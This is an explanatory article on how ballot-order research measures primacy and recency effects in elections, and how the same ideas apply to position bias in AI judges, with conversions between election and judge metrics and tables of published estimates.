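# What ballot order research teaches about correcting position bias in AI evaluators

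## Order effects on ballots and in AI judging, and how they are measured

An order effect is a change in a choice caused by the order in which the options appear. Political scientists have looked for order effects on ballots since at least the 1920s, because a candidate's place on the list may affect votes even though it has no bearing on the candidate's merits. More recently, researchers have looked for order effects in AI judges, language models that compare or grade the outputs of other models. They usually call the effect position bias.

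In the United States, state and local law determines the order in which a ballot lists the candidates for an office. According to the MIT Election Lab, the most common methods are a random lottery and ordering by party, though some states list candidates alphabetically, by incumbency or by who filed first. A few places also vary the order from one batch of ballots to the next. Alaska does this, so in its 2026 Senate race, which had two candidates named Sullivan, some voters could get a ballot with the two Sullivans next to each other. Under any of these rules, each voter sees the names in only one order.

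*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt for an AI judge. The model reads a news article, then Summary A, then Summary B, and must say which summary it prefers, even if the two seem very close. It must also rate how much better the winner is on a scale from 1 to 3. This is a pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. An item's place in the list is its slot, so Summary A is in the first slot. The researcher can send the same prompt again with the two summaries swapped.

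Developers use these verdicts to rank model outputs, fill public leaderboards and train reward models, which score another model's answers while it learns (Yagubyan, 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*). Judges also pick the best of several candidate answers to one question, and this procedure inherits any bias in the ranking (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026). Yorke (2026) points out in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that single verdicts can also become preference labels for training, tests of whether a new version of a model has got worse, or evidence in a safety review.

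### Two directions and three remedies

Order effects include primacy, a preference for the option presented first, and recency, a preference for the option presented last. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, expect primacy when people read their options, as on a ballot, and recency when they hear them, as in a telephone interview. They reason that people save effort by taking the most accessible option that is good enough, and that the most accessible option is the first on a page and the last in a spoken list. AI judges show both primacy and recency.

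Three remedies recur in research on ballots and on AI judges. Randomization sets the order by chance, either once for everyone or separately for each voter or comparison. California orders candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet. Rotation moves the list along one step at a time, so that every option occupies every position equally often. New York City rotated the names from precinct to precinct in its 1998 Democratic primary, so each candidate was listed first in a nearly equal number of small precincts. Swap-and-average, the usual procedure for AI judges, is rotation with two options. The judge compares the pair in both orders, and the two verdicts are averaged.

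In statistical adjustment, the analyst fits a model of the choices that includes a term for order, estimates how much order contributed, and removes that part from the results. *DIAL* (2026) traces this idea for paired comparisons to Davidson and Beaver (1977), who started from a standard model in which the difference in strength between two options sets the odds of winning, and let the order of presentation shift those odds. *BayesJudge* (2026) fits a separate position term for each AI judge. The estimate is near zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (−0.11) and shows a strong bias toward the second slot for Claude-Haiku-4.5 (−2.35).

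### What election studies measure

Election researchers report two quantities, and the more common is the change in vote share from being listed first. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, define it using two vote shares for each candidate in each district. Y(1) is the share if the ballot lists the candidate first, and Y(0) is the share if it lists the candidate anywhere else. The effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all districts. Each district votes on one ballot, so only one of the two shares can be observed there. The estimate therefore has to compare districts that listed the candidate first with districts that did not, and the comparison is sound only if the candidate's position in each district was decided by chance.

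The estimated benefit of being listed first depends on what first place is compared with, and that choice can matter more than the effect itself. In California in 2000, George W. Bush was one of seven candidates for president. Ho and Imai estimate that being listed first gained him 9.4 percentage points when they compare districts where he was first with districts where he was last, but about 1 point when they compare first place with all the other positions together. The larger estimate rests on far fewer districts, and Republican registration in those districts, which the ballot order could not have affected, differed in almost the same pattern.

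Koppell and Steen use a different baseline, an even split. They count the votes each slot received, regardless of which candidate was in it. Four candidates ran for governor in the New York primary, so each slot would have received 25% of the vote if order did not matter. The top slot received 27.3%, and they report an advantage of 2.3 points. But that gain came from the other three slots, which averaged a little over 24%. The net order effect, meaning an option's vote share or win rate when listed first minus its share when listed later, is therefore about 3 points. With n candidates under full rotation, the net order effect is the advantage over an even split multiplied by n/(n − 1). This factor is 4/3 in this race and 2 in any two-candidate race.

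The other quantity is the change in the chance of winning. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, measure it in California city council and school board elections. If K of the N candidates in a race win seats and order does not matter, each ballot position has a K/N chance of producing a winner. Summing these chances over races gives the expected number of winners from each position, and the measure is the gap between that number and the actual count. In the simplest case, 1,717 races with two candidates and one seat, each position should have produced 858.5 winners, but the first produced 912 and the second 805. The first-listed candidate therefore won 53.1% of the time, 3.1 points above the expected 50% and 6.2 points above the second-listed candidate.

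A change in vote share does not show how much the chance of winning changed, because a few points decide a race only if it was already close. Counting the close races, as several studies had done, is not enough either, because the winner may not have been listed first. Meredith and Salant cite an Australian study with 40 races in which the estimated advantage of first place was larger than the winner's margin. The winner had been listed first in only five of them.

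### What judge studies measure

To measure order effects in an AI judge, researchers collect many pairs of answers and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the judge must name a winner, a pair of answers X and Y has four possible outcomes. X wins both times, Y wins both times, the judge picks the first slot both times, or it picks the second slot both times. In the last two cases, the judge's preferred answer changed only because the answers swapped places. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, call this a position flip.

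The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot in both orders. It is the sum of the primacy rate (the share of all pairs on which the judge picks the first slot both times) and the recency rate (the share of all pairs on which it picks the second slot both times), which Zarei and colleagues report separately. The net order effect is the primacy rate minus the recency rate.

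The table works this through for two imaginary judges, each of which sees the same 100 pairs in both orders.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X wins both times | 40 | 40 |
| Y wins both times | 20 | 20 |
| First slot wins both times (primacy) | 30 | 20 |
| Second slot wins both times (recency) | 10 | 20 |
| X's win rate when first | 70% | 60% |
| X's win rate when second | 50% | 60% |
| Net order effect | 20 points | 0 points |
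| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |

Under Judge 1, X wins 70 pairs when it is listed first, made up of the 40 it wins in either position and the 30 in which the first slot always wins. When X is listed second, it wins 50, made up of the same 40 and the 10 in which the second slot always wins. Subtracting cancels the 40 and leaves 30 − 10 = 20 points. Y wins 50% of pairs when listed first and 30% when listed second, which is also a 20-point difference. The flip rate is 30 + 10 = 40%.

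Judge 2 also flips on 40 pairs, but its flips are split evenly between favoring the first answer and favoring the second, so X wins 60% of the time in either position. Anyone who looked only at win rates would conclude that this judge has no position bias. Win rates may be enough for deciding which answerer is better overall, since both judges give X 60% once the two orders are averaged. But if the verdict on each pair is used as a training label, Judge 2 is as much of a problem as Judge 1, because the label depends on the order for 40 of the 100 pairs.

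When AI judges flip their choice after two answers swap places, the flips can nearly cancel out or almost all favor one slot. Zarei and colleagues asked four models to compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, 1,200 pairs in all. With the summaries placed before the article, GPT-OSS-120b picked the first slot in both orders on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 12.3%, for a flip rate of about 24% and a net order effect of −1 point. With the article placed first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot in both orders on 52.3% of pairs and the second on 1.0%, for a flip rate of about 53% and a net order effect of 51 points. DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate was only about twice GPT-OSS-120b's, even though it leaned strongly toward the first slot and GPT-OSS-120b had almost no net lean.

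Both measures depend on the pairs as well as on the judge. If every pair has one excellent answer and one useless one, even a judge that strongly favors the first slot may pick the excellent answer every time, and both measures will be zero. Two further terms describe the judge separately from the pairs. First-slot preference, written D, is the net order effect between two equally good answers. It ranges from −1, if the judge always picks the second of two such answers, to 1, if it always picks the first. Sensitivity is how strongly the judge's choices respond to a difference in quality.

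If the judge may answer "equal", it can pick a winner in one order and call a tie in the other, which fits none of the four outcomes above. The flip rate counts only pairs on which the same slot wins twice. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's flip rate was 27.1% when it had to choose a winner (with the article first) and 12.8% when the prompt allowed a tie. But with ties allowed, it answered "equal" in exactly one order on another 26.4% of pairs, so the share of pairs with some disagreement between orders rose to 39.2%.

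### Flips and noise

A judge's verdict may change after a swap even when the order of the answers had no effect, because the judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Many language models choose their words partly at random, and even with the randomness turned down, a model running on a company's servers can answer the same prompt differently twice. Flips therefore have to be compared with repetition stability, which measures how often an identical prompt gets an identical verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calculates it by running each prompt several times, taking the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and averaging that share over prompts.

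A judge with no position bias can still flip because its choices vary from run to run. Suppose it picks X with probability q on every run, whatever the order. Two runs then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If q is 0.9, repetition stability is also 0.9, yet the judge will flip on 18% of pairs. Half of these flips will look like primacy and half like recency, because each pattern has probability q(1 − q). Noise therefore raises the flip rate but, apart from sampling error, doesn't change the net order effect. The right baseline for a flip rate is the rate at which two runs in the same order disagree.

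Shaik and colleagues tested four small open-weight models as judges, set always to choose the most probable next word. On 100 pairs of answers, repeating the prompt in the same order changed no verdict for any judge. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, and all of these changes were order effects.

In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a verdict flipped because of the order or because of random variation between runs. Zarei and colleagues ran identical prompts three times on 50 of their articles. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts from one run to the next and flipped on about 46% of pairs, so almost all of its flipping comes from the order. GPT-OSS-120b, which samples at random while it reasons, changed 14.9% of its verdicts between identical runs and flipped on 21% to 26% of pairs, so more than half of its flip rate may be noise. Its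 nearly equal primacy and recency rates also suggest noise, but they could also arise if the judge favored the first slot on some pairs and the second on others.

Averaging the two orders does not remove the noise either. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 test prompts in both orders, averaged the two verdicts for each prompt, and then repeated the procedure unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the changes mostly canceled in the overall score.

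Yagubyan also reports a "flip rate" but defines it differently, as the share of 50 repeated trials that departed from the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6% for two OpenAI models. Those trials shuffled the order of the answers, so the figure combines noise and order effects without separating them. For the imaginary unbiased judge with q = 0.9, Yagubyan's rate would be 10%, and the flip rate as defined above would be 18%.

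### Why ballot and judge figures need converting

An electorate may well contain the same four types as the table: people who vote for X in either order, people who vote for Y in either order, people who vote for the top name and people who vote for the bottom one. But a researcher cannot show a voter the ballot in both orders and have the voter forget the first, so each voter reveals one choice under one order. The researcher observes only X's share among voters who saw X first and X's share among voters who saw X second.

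Suppose those shares are 70% and 50%. Several different electorates could produce them. One matches Judge 1, with 40% of voters going by the slot. In another, 50% are loyal to X, 30% are loyal to Y and 20% take the top name, so 20% go by the slot. In a third, 20% are loyal to X, 50% take the top name and 30% take the bottom one, so 80% go by the slot. The returns show that primacy exceeds recency by 20 points, but the sum of the two could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Ballot studies can therefore measure only the net order effect, however large the sample and however well officials randomize the order.

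Researchers sometimes report an AI judge's order effect the way ballot studies do, and the same limit then applies. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had a model, Gemini-3.5-flash, compare video edits by human professionals with edits by an AI system. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, a net order effect of 35.4 points. Repeated runs in the same order agreed 83% to 87% of the time, so noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large. However, the flip rate can't be calculated from the two win rates alone. If every comparison produced a winner, the flip rate is between 35.4% and 75.8%.

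Judge studies report order effects in different ways. *MEDit-Bench* also gives the judge's preference for the first video as 17.7 points, half the 35.4-point difference between the two orders, because it measures from their average. The preference fairness score of Shi and colleagues is positive for recency, meaning that the judge favors the later response. *BayesJudge* reports direction as a share of the flips. Of the pairs on which GPT-4o-mini clearly chose by position, it chose the second response in 91%. Converting that share into a flip rate or a net order effect requires the total number of pairs.

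The next table puts some of the published numbers on a common footing. A positive net order effect favors the first slot.

| Source and case | Figure as published | Net order effect | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppell and Steen, governor's primary, four candidates | 27.3% for the top slot against an even 25% | about 3 points of vote share | unknown |
| Meredith and Salant, two candidates, one seat | 912 and 805 winners | 6.2 points in the chance of winning | unknown |
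| *MEDit-Bench*, human against AI edits | 55.6% when first, 20.2% when second | 35.4 points | 35.4% to 75.8% |
| Zarei and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | primacy 11.3%, recency 12.3% | −1 point | 24% |
| Zarei and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | primacy 52.3%, recency 1.0% | 51 points | 53% |
| Shaik and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | flip rate 31.5% | between −31.5 and 31.5 points | 31.5% |

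The bottom row shows why the conversion is necessary. The 2.3 points from the New York primary is a surplus over an even split, left after primacy and recency among the voters have canceled, while the 31.5% for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight judge, adds primacy and recency together. The two figures therefore don't show that the judge is more than ten times as sensitive to order as the voters were. The judge's net order effect could be larger than the voters', zero, or in the opposite direction, and the flip rate alone is not enough to tell which. That requires counting how many of the flipped verdicts favored each slot.

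## How large order effects are in elections, and when

The net order effect of being listed first is usually a gain of one to three percentage points of the vote. It is close to zero for well-known offices such as president or mayor, and four points or more in some obscure races.

### The main estimates

Before the 1990s the evidence was poor. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) reviewed 24 earlier studies, most of which only tested whether candidates near the top of the list did better. Most of those lists were alphabetical, so any advantage may have come from voters preferring names early in the alphabet rather than from the candidates' position on the page. Only six studies compared voters who had seen different orders. Four of the six lacked a sound test of statistical significance, and the other two found no order effect.

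Miller and Krosnick then analyzed 118 races from the 1992 general election in Ohio's three largest counties, where officials rotated the names by precinct, as in New York City. Order had a statistically significant effect in 57 of the races, nearly always in favor of the first name. In two-candidate races, the statistically significant gains for first place averaged 2.74 points, and the largest was 5.04. Gains that were not statistically significant averaged only 1.14 points, so the typical gain across all the races was smaller than 2.74.

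Koppell and Steen found larger effects in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, where party labels could not help voters choose because all the candidates were Democrats. Candidates did better when listed first than in any other position in 71 of 79 contests. The advantage of first place over an even split was 1.6 to 2.3 points in the four statewide races and had a median of 3.6 points in the 75 local ones. These figures understate the gap between statewide and local races, because most local contests had only two candidates. Converted to net order effects, the statewide advantages are 2.4 to 3.1 points, while a 3.6-point advantage over an even split in a two-candidate race is a 7.2-point difference between first and second. The local results are noisy, ranging from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 11.4, and only 17 of the 75 were significantly above an even split.

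The economist Darren Grant reported an even larger effect in *The Ballot Order Effect Is Huge* (2017), a study of the 2014 primaries in Texas. Each Texas county draws its own ballot order, so the same candidates appear in different orders across the state. In low-profile races, moving from last place to first raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten percentage points.

Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, have far more data: about 23,000 local races in California between 1996 and 2023, with more than 85,000 candidates. The state draws its random alphabet after the deadline for entering the race. Firoozi and Carney estimate the gain from first place with a regression:

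vote share = β × First + θ(N) + ΓX + ε

"First" is 1 for the candidate at the top of the list and 0 for everyone else. θ(N) is a separate baseline for each number of candidates N. X contains characteristics of the candidate and the race, Γ contains their weights, and ε is everything else that affected the candidate's vote share. β is the average difference in vote share between first-listed and later-listed candidates in races with the same number of candidates.

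The baselines are essential because first-listed candidates are more likely than later-listed ones to be in small fields, where the average share is higher. Suppose order has no effect, and candidates split the vote equally in one race with two candidates and another with five. The two first-listed candidates get 50% and 20%, an average of 35%. Of the five later-listed candidates, one gets 50% and four get 20%, an average of 26%. First place appears to be worth nine points. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) found this problem in its data on 29,076 California local races. First-listed candidates averaged 33% of the vote and later-listed ones 22.9%, a gap of ten points. The gap fell to between 1.3 and 1.5 points when the comparison was limited to races with the same number of candidates.

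Firoozi and Carney's estimate of β is 1.51 points, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. Adding the characteristics in X hardly changes it, as expected if the order was random. Almost all of the gain comes from being listed first. In races with at least three candidates, the candidate listed first gains 1.36 points, and a candidate loses only about 0.05 points with each further step down the list.

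### From votes to winners

Meredith and Salant examined 7,846 races for city councils and school and college boards in California, including races with several seats. First-listed candidates won office 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if order made no difference, so they won about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise have lost. Most of the offsetting losses were among candidates in the middle of the list, who won about 2.5 percentage points less often than expected. Freeder and colleagues, who compare first place with all later places, estimate that being listed first raises the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points.

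The estimated gain from first place exceeded the winner's margin in 4 of the 118 Ohio races and 7 of the 79 New York contests. Ohio State University's news release on the Ohio study, *Candidates Whose Names Are First On Ballot Receive Election Boost*, gives the equivalent figure as 3% of races, in which the winner would have depended on which name officials put first if they had used a single order.

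One of the seven New York contests shows why that last condition matters. In a four-way primary for a seat in the US House of Representatives, Anthony Weiner beat Melinda Katz by 1.1% of the vote, and the estimated advantage of first place was 2.1 points. Katz led by 3,575 votes to 3,282 on ballots that listed her first, and Weiner led by 3,729 to 3,110 on ballots that listed him first. Weiner was also slightly ahead on ballots that listed one of the other two candidates first. If the whole district had used a single order, Katz would probably have won if listed first, while Weiner would have won more easily if he had been first.

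Ballot order could have decided each of the seven New York contests, as it could each of the 40 Australian races. Whether it did also depends on how much the first-listed candidate gained and whether the order helped or hurt the runner-up. Meredith and Salant's count of winners shows how often order changes the result, but not in which races.

Researchers also disagree about how much these numbers matter. Miller and Krosnick concluded that name order had probably done little to undermine American democracy. Koppell and Steen objected that this conclusion rested only on general elections. Where one party dominates, its primary may be the only real contest, and order effects in primaries were larger.

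### Information about the office

Order matters most when voters know little about the candidates. Miller and Krosnick estimated how much voters knew about each race by counting how often newspapers mentioned the candidates and how many people went to the polls but skipped that race. Name order had stronger effects in races with little publicity. In the presidential race, moving from last to first on the ballot changed George H. W. Bush's and Bill Clinton's vote shares by less than half a percentage point in every county, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

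Firoozi and Carney found the same pattern across levels of local government. Being listed first added 0.9 points in races for county offices, 1.2 points for city offices and 2.0 points in special districts, which run single services such as water supply. They also used Google searches to measure public interest in each office. The predicted gain fell from 2.3 points for the least-searched office to about zero for the most-searched.

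The next table gives Firoozi and Carney's estimates for some individual offices. They report offices other than mayor as differences from the mayoral figure, so the table adds that figure to each difference.

| Office | Gain from first place, in points of vote share |
|---|---|
| Mayor | −0.1 |
| Law and justice offices | −0.1 |
| County supervisor | 1.2 |
| City council | 1.3 |
| School board | 1.9 |
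| School superintendent | 4.0 |
| Public finance offices | 4.0 |

The largest estimates are the least certain. The difference from mayoral races has a margin of error of about 2.4 points for public finance offices and 3.8 points for superintendents. Law and justice offices do not fit the pattern well, because they attract much less attention than mayoral races but their estimated gain is no larger. In Ohio, however, some of the largest effects were in races for judge.

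Firoozi and Carney take the highest figures to mean that about one voter in twenty used no information about the candidates in those races. That share is better read as a minimum, because election returns show only the net effect.

Order effects do not clearly depend on when an election is held. They might be larger in presidential elections for the same reason, since these bring out many people who have not followed local politics and give them a longer ballot. Freeder and colleagues estimate that being listed first gains a candidate 1.5 points in local races held alongside presidential elections and 1.1 points in other local races, but a difference that size could easily be chance. Meredith and Salant found no clear difference in how much being listed first affects the chance of winning between races held with and without a statewide general election. If timing matters, its effect is much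 smaller than that of the office being contested.

### The length of the list

Position should matter more in longer lists of candidates because they take more effort to read. The evidence for this is clearer at the bottom of the list than at the top. In races with five or more candidates, Firoozi and Carney estimate that being listed first adds 1.4 points and being listed last adds 0.6 points, relative to a steady slope down the list. With three or four candidates, the gains are 1.0 and 0.1 points. The difference between the two first-place gains is small enough to be due to chance.

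The recency gain in long lists is well established, but its absence from short ones is less certain. With three or four names, a bonus for last place is hard to separate from a steady change in votes down the list, and the estimate of 0.1 points has a margin of error of about 0.65. Firoozi and Carney describe the difference between short and long lists as statistically significant. Their published standard errors support this for the estimates that control for characteristics of the candidates and races, but not for the simpler ones. Meredith and Salant's results also suggest some recency gain, since last-listed candidates won slightly more often than those in the middle.

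Studies disagree on whether the advantage of being listed first grows with the number of candidates. In Meredith and Salant's data, it rises from 1.5 points in races with three or four candidates to 3.4 points in races with five to nine. They warn that races with more candidates may also differ in other ways that affect the result. Freeder and colleagues, using data from the same state archive, found about the same advantage regardless of the number of candidates.

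### Party labels

A party label gives voters a reason to choose someone they have never heard of, and Miller and Krosnick found weaker order effects in races where the ballot showed party labels. Labels don't always remove the effect, though. Meredith and Salant cite their own earlier work on city councils in Ohio, where being listed first helped candidates about as much in partisan elections as in nonpartisan ones. In Wyoming, according to the MIT Election Lab, Grant found that a rule favoring the prevailing party in the ballot order added two or more percentage points to that party's vote share in general elections.

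Where ballots omit party labels, some voters seem to infer a candidate's party from the order of the names. In *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025) studied statewide judicial races in North Carolina, each between one Democrat and one Republican. For years the ballot printed the party of presidential candidates but not of judicial candidates. If the Republican was listed first for president, a Republican voter who knew neither judicial candidate might assume the same order and vote for the top name. If that candidate was the Democrat, the voter had made what Arlotto and colleagues call a partisan-voting mistake.

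The 2016 election looks like an example. Donald Trump was listed first for president and carried 76 of the state's 100 counties. In the state Supreme Court race, which had no party labels, Michael Morgan was listed first. The Democrats had endorsed him, but he also carried 76 counties, including 52 of Trump's. The same ballot had five Court of Appeals races with party labels, and in each of them the Republican won at least 87% of the counties that Trump carried.

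To measure the mistakes, Arlotto and colleagues compared 13 races without labels from 2004 to 2016. The party order was the reverse of the presidential race's in six and the same in seven. A reversed order misleads voters on both sides, so their mistakes offset each other at least partly. If 15% of each party's voters choose the wrong judge in a precinct that is 60% Republican and 40% Democratic, the Republican judge loses 9 points and gains 6, a net loss of 3. In an evenly divided precinct, the losses and gains cancel. North Carolina as a whole is close to evenly divided, and the estimated average effect of reversing the order was zero.

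Arlotto and colleagues therefore let the effect vary with each precinct's presidential vote, and extended the estimated curve to an imaginary precinct where everyone supports the same party. No voters from the other party are there to offset the mistakes, so the candidate's whole loss consists of mistaken votes. By this estimate, 12.0% of Democratic partisans and 15.4% of Republican partisans voted for the wrong party's judge when the order was reversed. Both figures are uncertain, because their margins of error are seven to eight percentage points, the order varied across only 13 races, and a simpler regression gave 16.0% and 4.2%. The explanation itself has better support, because reversing the order had no detectable effect in 17 races that printed the judges' parties.

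This behavior is neither primacy nor recency, because the same person may choose the first name on one ballot and the second on another, depending on the order in a different race. Like the imaginary Judge 2, this real case has a net effect of zero even though many choices changed. Researchers could detect those changes in election returns only because the presidential vote shows roughly how many supporters of each party could have been misled.

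### Incumbency and the candidate's own qualities

Miller and Krosnick found that order matters less in a race that includes an incumbent, whose name voters may recognize. Meredith and Salant found no clear difference between races in which every incumbent was running again and races with an open seat, though their estimate of the order effect was slightly larger when every incumbent was running.

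In the California studies, incumbents gain more than challengers from being listed first. According to Firoozi and Carney, first place adds 2.9 points to an incumbent's vote share and 0.9 points to anyone else's. Meredith and Salant found that it raises an incumbent's chance of winning by 2.0 points more than it raises a challenger's.

California's ballot also prints each candidate's occupation, and being listed first helps candidates more when their occupation suits the office. In races for school board and superintendent, Firoozi and Carney estimate a gain of 3.0 points for educators and 1.7 for others. For city council, the gain is 2.8 points for candidates with experience in city government and 1.0 for others. These differences remain in races without an incumbent, though the estimates are less precise. Candidates with less relevant titles gain less, with 0.6 points for businesspeople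 and 0.4 for those with legal occupations.

Firoozi and Carney suggest that many voters read down the list and stop at the first person who seems qualified, which could explain these differences. A weak candidate at the top gains little from such voters, because they read on. If the whole effect came from people who choose the top name without reading it, every candidate would gain about the same.

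This habit of taking the first acceptable option is called satisficing, and Meredith and Salant tested it with races that fill several seats. In a race for three seats, each voter has three votes. Someone who reads down the list and votes for every acceptable candidate will always have a vote left when they reach the second name, so the first and second candidates should do equally well. But first-listed candidates won such races 6.9 percentage points more often than second-listed ones. Some voters may not have known that they had more than one vote, but a version of the model that allowed for this did not fit the results either. Satisficing in its simple form may explain part of the order effect, but it can't explain all of it.

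The gain from first place also varies with the race and gender that a candidate's name suggests. Freeder and colleagues estimated both from the first names and surnames of candidates who were not incumbents. First place added 1.9 points to the vote share of non-white candidates and 1.2 points to that of white candidates, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It raised the chance of winning by almost nine points for non-white women and by just under 2.5 points for white men.

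Freeder and colleagues think that being listed first draws attention to candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook. Two of their findings fit this idea. The gain from first position did not differ by race among incumbents, who are already familiar to voters. It also hardly differed by race in elections held apart from national ones, where voters probably know more about local politics. But non-white candidates gained about three points from first position in the least Democratic counties and about one point in the most Democratic, while white candidates gained about one point everywhere. We cannot tell from the data whether attention, prejudice or assumptions about a candidate's politics caused this pattern.

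Both teams found that the gain from being listed first depends on the candidate, though their estimates differ. Firoozi and Carney found that women gain about half a point more than men, while Freeder and colleagues found a smaller difference that could be due to chance. For non-incumbents, Firoozi and Carney estimate a gain of 0.9 points, and Freeder and colleagues estimate 1.3 or more. Subtracting the average gain of 1.5 points from every first-listed candidate would therefore take too much from some and too little from others.

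### Small effects, null results and why estimates vary

Some studies have found little or no advantage in being listed first. According to the MIT Election Lab, Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen found that some candidates in California's 1998 general election lost votes when listed first, and that being last helped about as often as being first. The Lab also notes that Ho and Imai found effects in general elections only for minor parties. Meredith and Salant report that being first gained candidates about one percentage point in Australian House of Representatives elections.

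Much of the disagreement comes from which elections researchers studied. Studies of general elections for major offices, with well-known candidates and party labels, tend to find small effects. The largest estimates come from primaries and obscure local offices.

The size of the estimate also depends on the comparison used, as it did for Bush's share in California. The table lists the main estimates and the comparison used for each, with Koppell and Steen's figures converted to net order effects.

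| Study | Races | First place compared with | Gain in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Krosnick | Ohio 1992, two-candidate races with a significant gain | second place | 2.7 points |
| Koppell and Steen | New York City 1998, statewide offices | all other places | 2.4 to 3.1 points |
| Grant | Texas 2014, low-profile primaries | last place | nearly 10 points |
| Firoozi and Carney | California 1996 to 2023, local offices | all other places | 1.5 points |
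| Freeder and colleagues | California 1995 to 2021, local offices | all other places | 1.3 to 1.5 points |

Meredith and Salant multiply each candidate's vote share by the number of seats, so the shares in a three-seat race add up to 300% and need a further conversion. In races with six candidates for three seats, they report a first-place advantage of 4.1 points over an even split. Multiplying by 6/5 turns this into a difference of 4.9 points between first place and the others. Dividing by three expresses that difference as a share of all votes cast, 1.6 points, which is close to Firoozi and Carney's average.

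The effect of ballot order can vary between counties in the same race. In a 1992 contest for the Ohio Supreme Court, being listed first added 5.0 percentage points to a candidate's vote share in Franklin County, 4.0 in Hamilton County and 0.6 in Cuyahoga County. Some of the counties used different voting equipment, but Hamilton and Cuyahoga both used punch cards, so equipment alone cannot explain the variation. Miller and Krosnick found that order generally had stronger effects in counties where voters knew less about politics.

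## How large order effects are in AI judges, and when

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al.) and *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Wang et al.) showed in 2023 that an AI judge could change its verdict when two answers swapped places. The judges in those tests most often favored the first answer. Later studies have found net order effects ranging from 69 points in favor of the first answer to about 88 points in favor of the second.

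### The range across judges

Shi and colleagues had 15 judges make over 150,000 judgments on two benchmarks. MTBench covers general tasks such as writing, math and role-play, and DevBench covers software design documents. Judges compared every answer with a fixed baseline, which was an older model's answer on MTBench and a human's on DevBench. The published consistency score is the share of pairs on which a judge preferred the same answer in both orders. On the remaining pairs, its verdict changed with the order.

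The direction of the effect takes a little algebra to recover. Let p be the primacy rate and r the recency rate. The preference fairness score weights each rate by its share of the flips and takes the difference:

r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p) = (r² − p²)/(r + p) = r − p

The net order effect is p − r, which is the score with its sign reversed. The table gives the converted results for seven judges. As before, a positive effect favors the first slot.

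| Judge | MTBench, verdict changed | MTBench, net order effect | DevBench, verdict changed | DevBench, net order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | −2 points | 17% | 13 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | −1 point | 24% | −22 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 5 points | 11% | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 12 points | 20% | 12 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41% | −32 points | 29% | −23 points |
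| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | −18 points | 77% | −75 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21% | −5 points | 88% | −88 points |

A judge's position bias on one task doesn't reliably predict its bias on another. Llama 4 Scout, one of seven models added in a supplementary test, had almost no net lean on MTBench but chose the second slot in nearly every pair on DevBench. GPT-4 leaned slightly toward the second slot on one benchmark and clearly toward the first on the other. The paper is inconsistent about which benchmark allowed ties. For the benchmark that did, the changed verdicts may include pairs that were tied in only one order, and the net figures are approximate.

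Some of the changed verdicts are noise. Repetition stability was above 0.85 for most judges. With three runs per prompt, the rate at which two identical runs disagree is at most twice the gap between the stability score and 1. GPT-4's stability on MTBench was 0.97, so noise could account for up to 6 of the 18 percentage points of verdicts that changed. Claude 3 Haiku's was 0.89, so noise could account for up to 22 of its 43 points. Shi and colleagues are right that chance does not explain position bias in capable judges, but it may explain up to about half of the changed verdicts in a weaker one.

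They also gave four of the judges three answers at a time, rotating the list so that each answer came first once. GPT-4o picked the same winner in every order 76% of the time with pairs and 68% with three answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 70% to 34%. Some decline was inevitable, because three verdicts had to match instead of two. A judge choosing at random would pick the same winner every time for half of the pairs and one in nine of the lists of three.

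*BayesJudge* reports how often each of three judges picked the same slot twice. The judges compared summaries of the same news article, written by 16 systems, and could declare a tie. The paper doesn't give a total for these counts, but they must cover all 1,000 pairs drawn for the experiment, because Claude-Haiku-4.5 disagreed with itself on 908 pairs and only 800 were set aside for training.

| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Tie in one order only | Flip rate | Net order effect |
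|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 10.6% | −3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 30.0% | −25 points |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 79.5% | −79 points |

The net order effects here count only the pairs in which the same slot won in both orders. All three judges favored the second slot, but Claude-Haiku-4.5 did so so strongly that swapping the order changed the winner in all but 92 of its 1,000 verdicts. The prompt asked for a single letter and no explanation. That may have made the bias worse, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly balanced with the same prompt.

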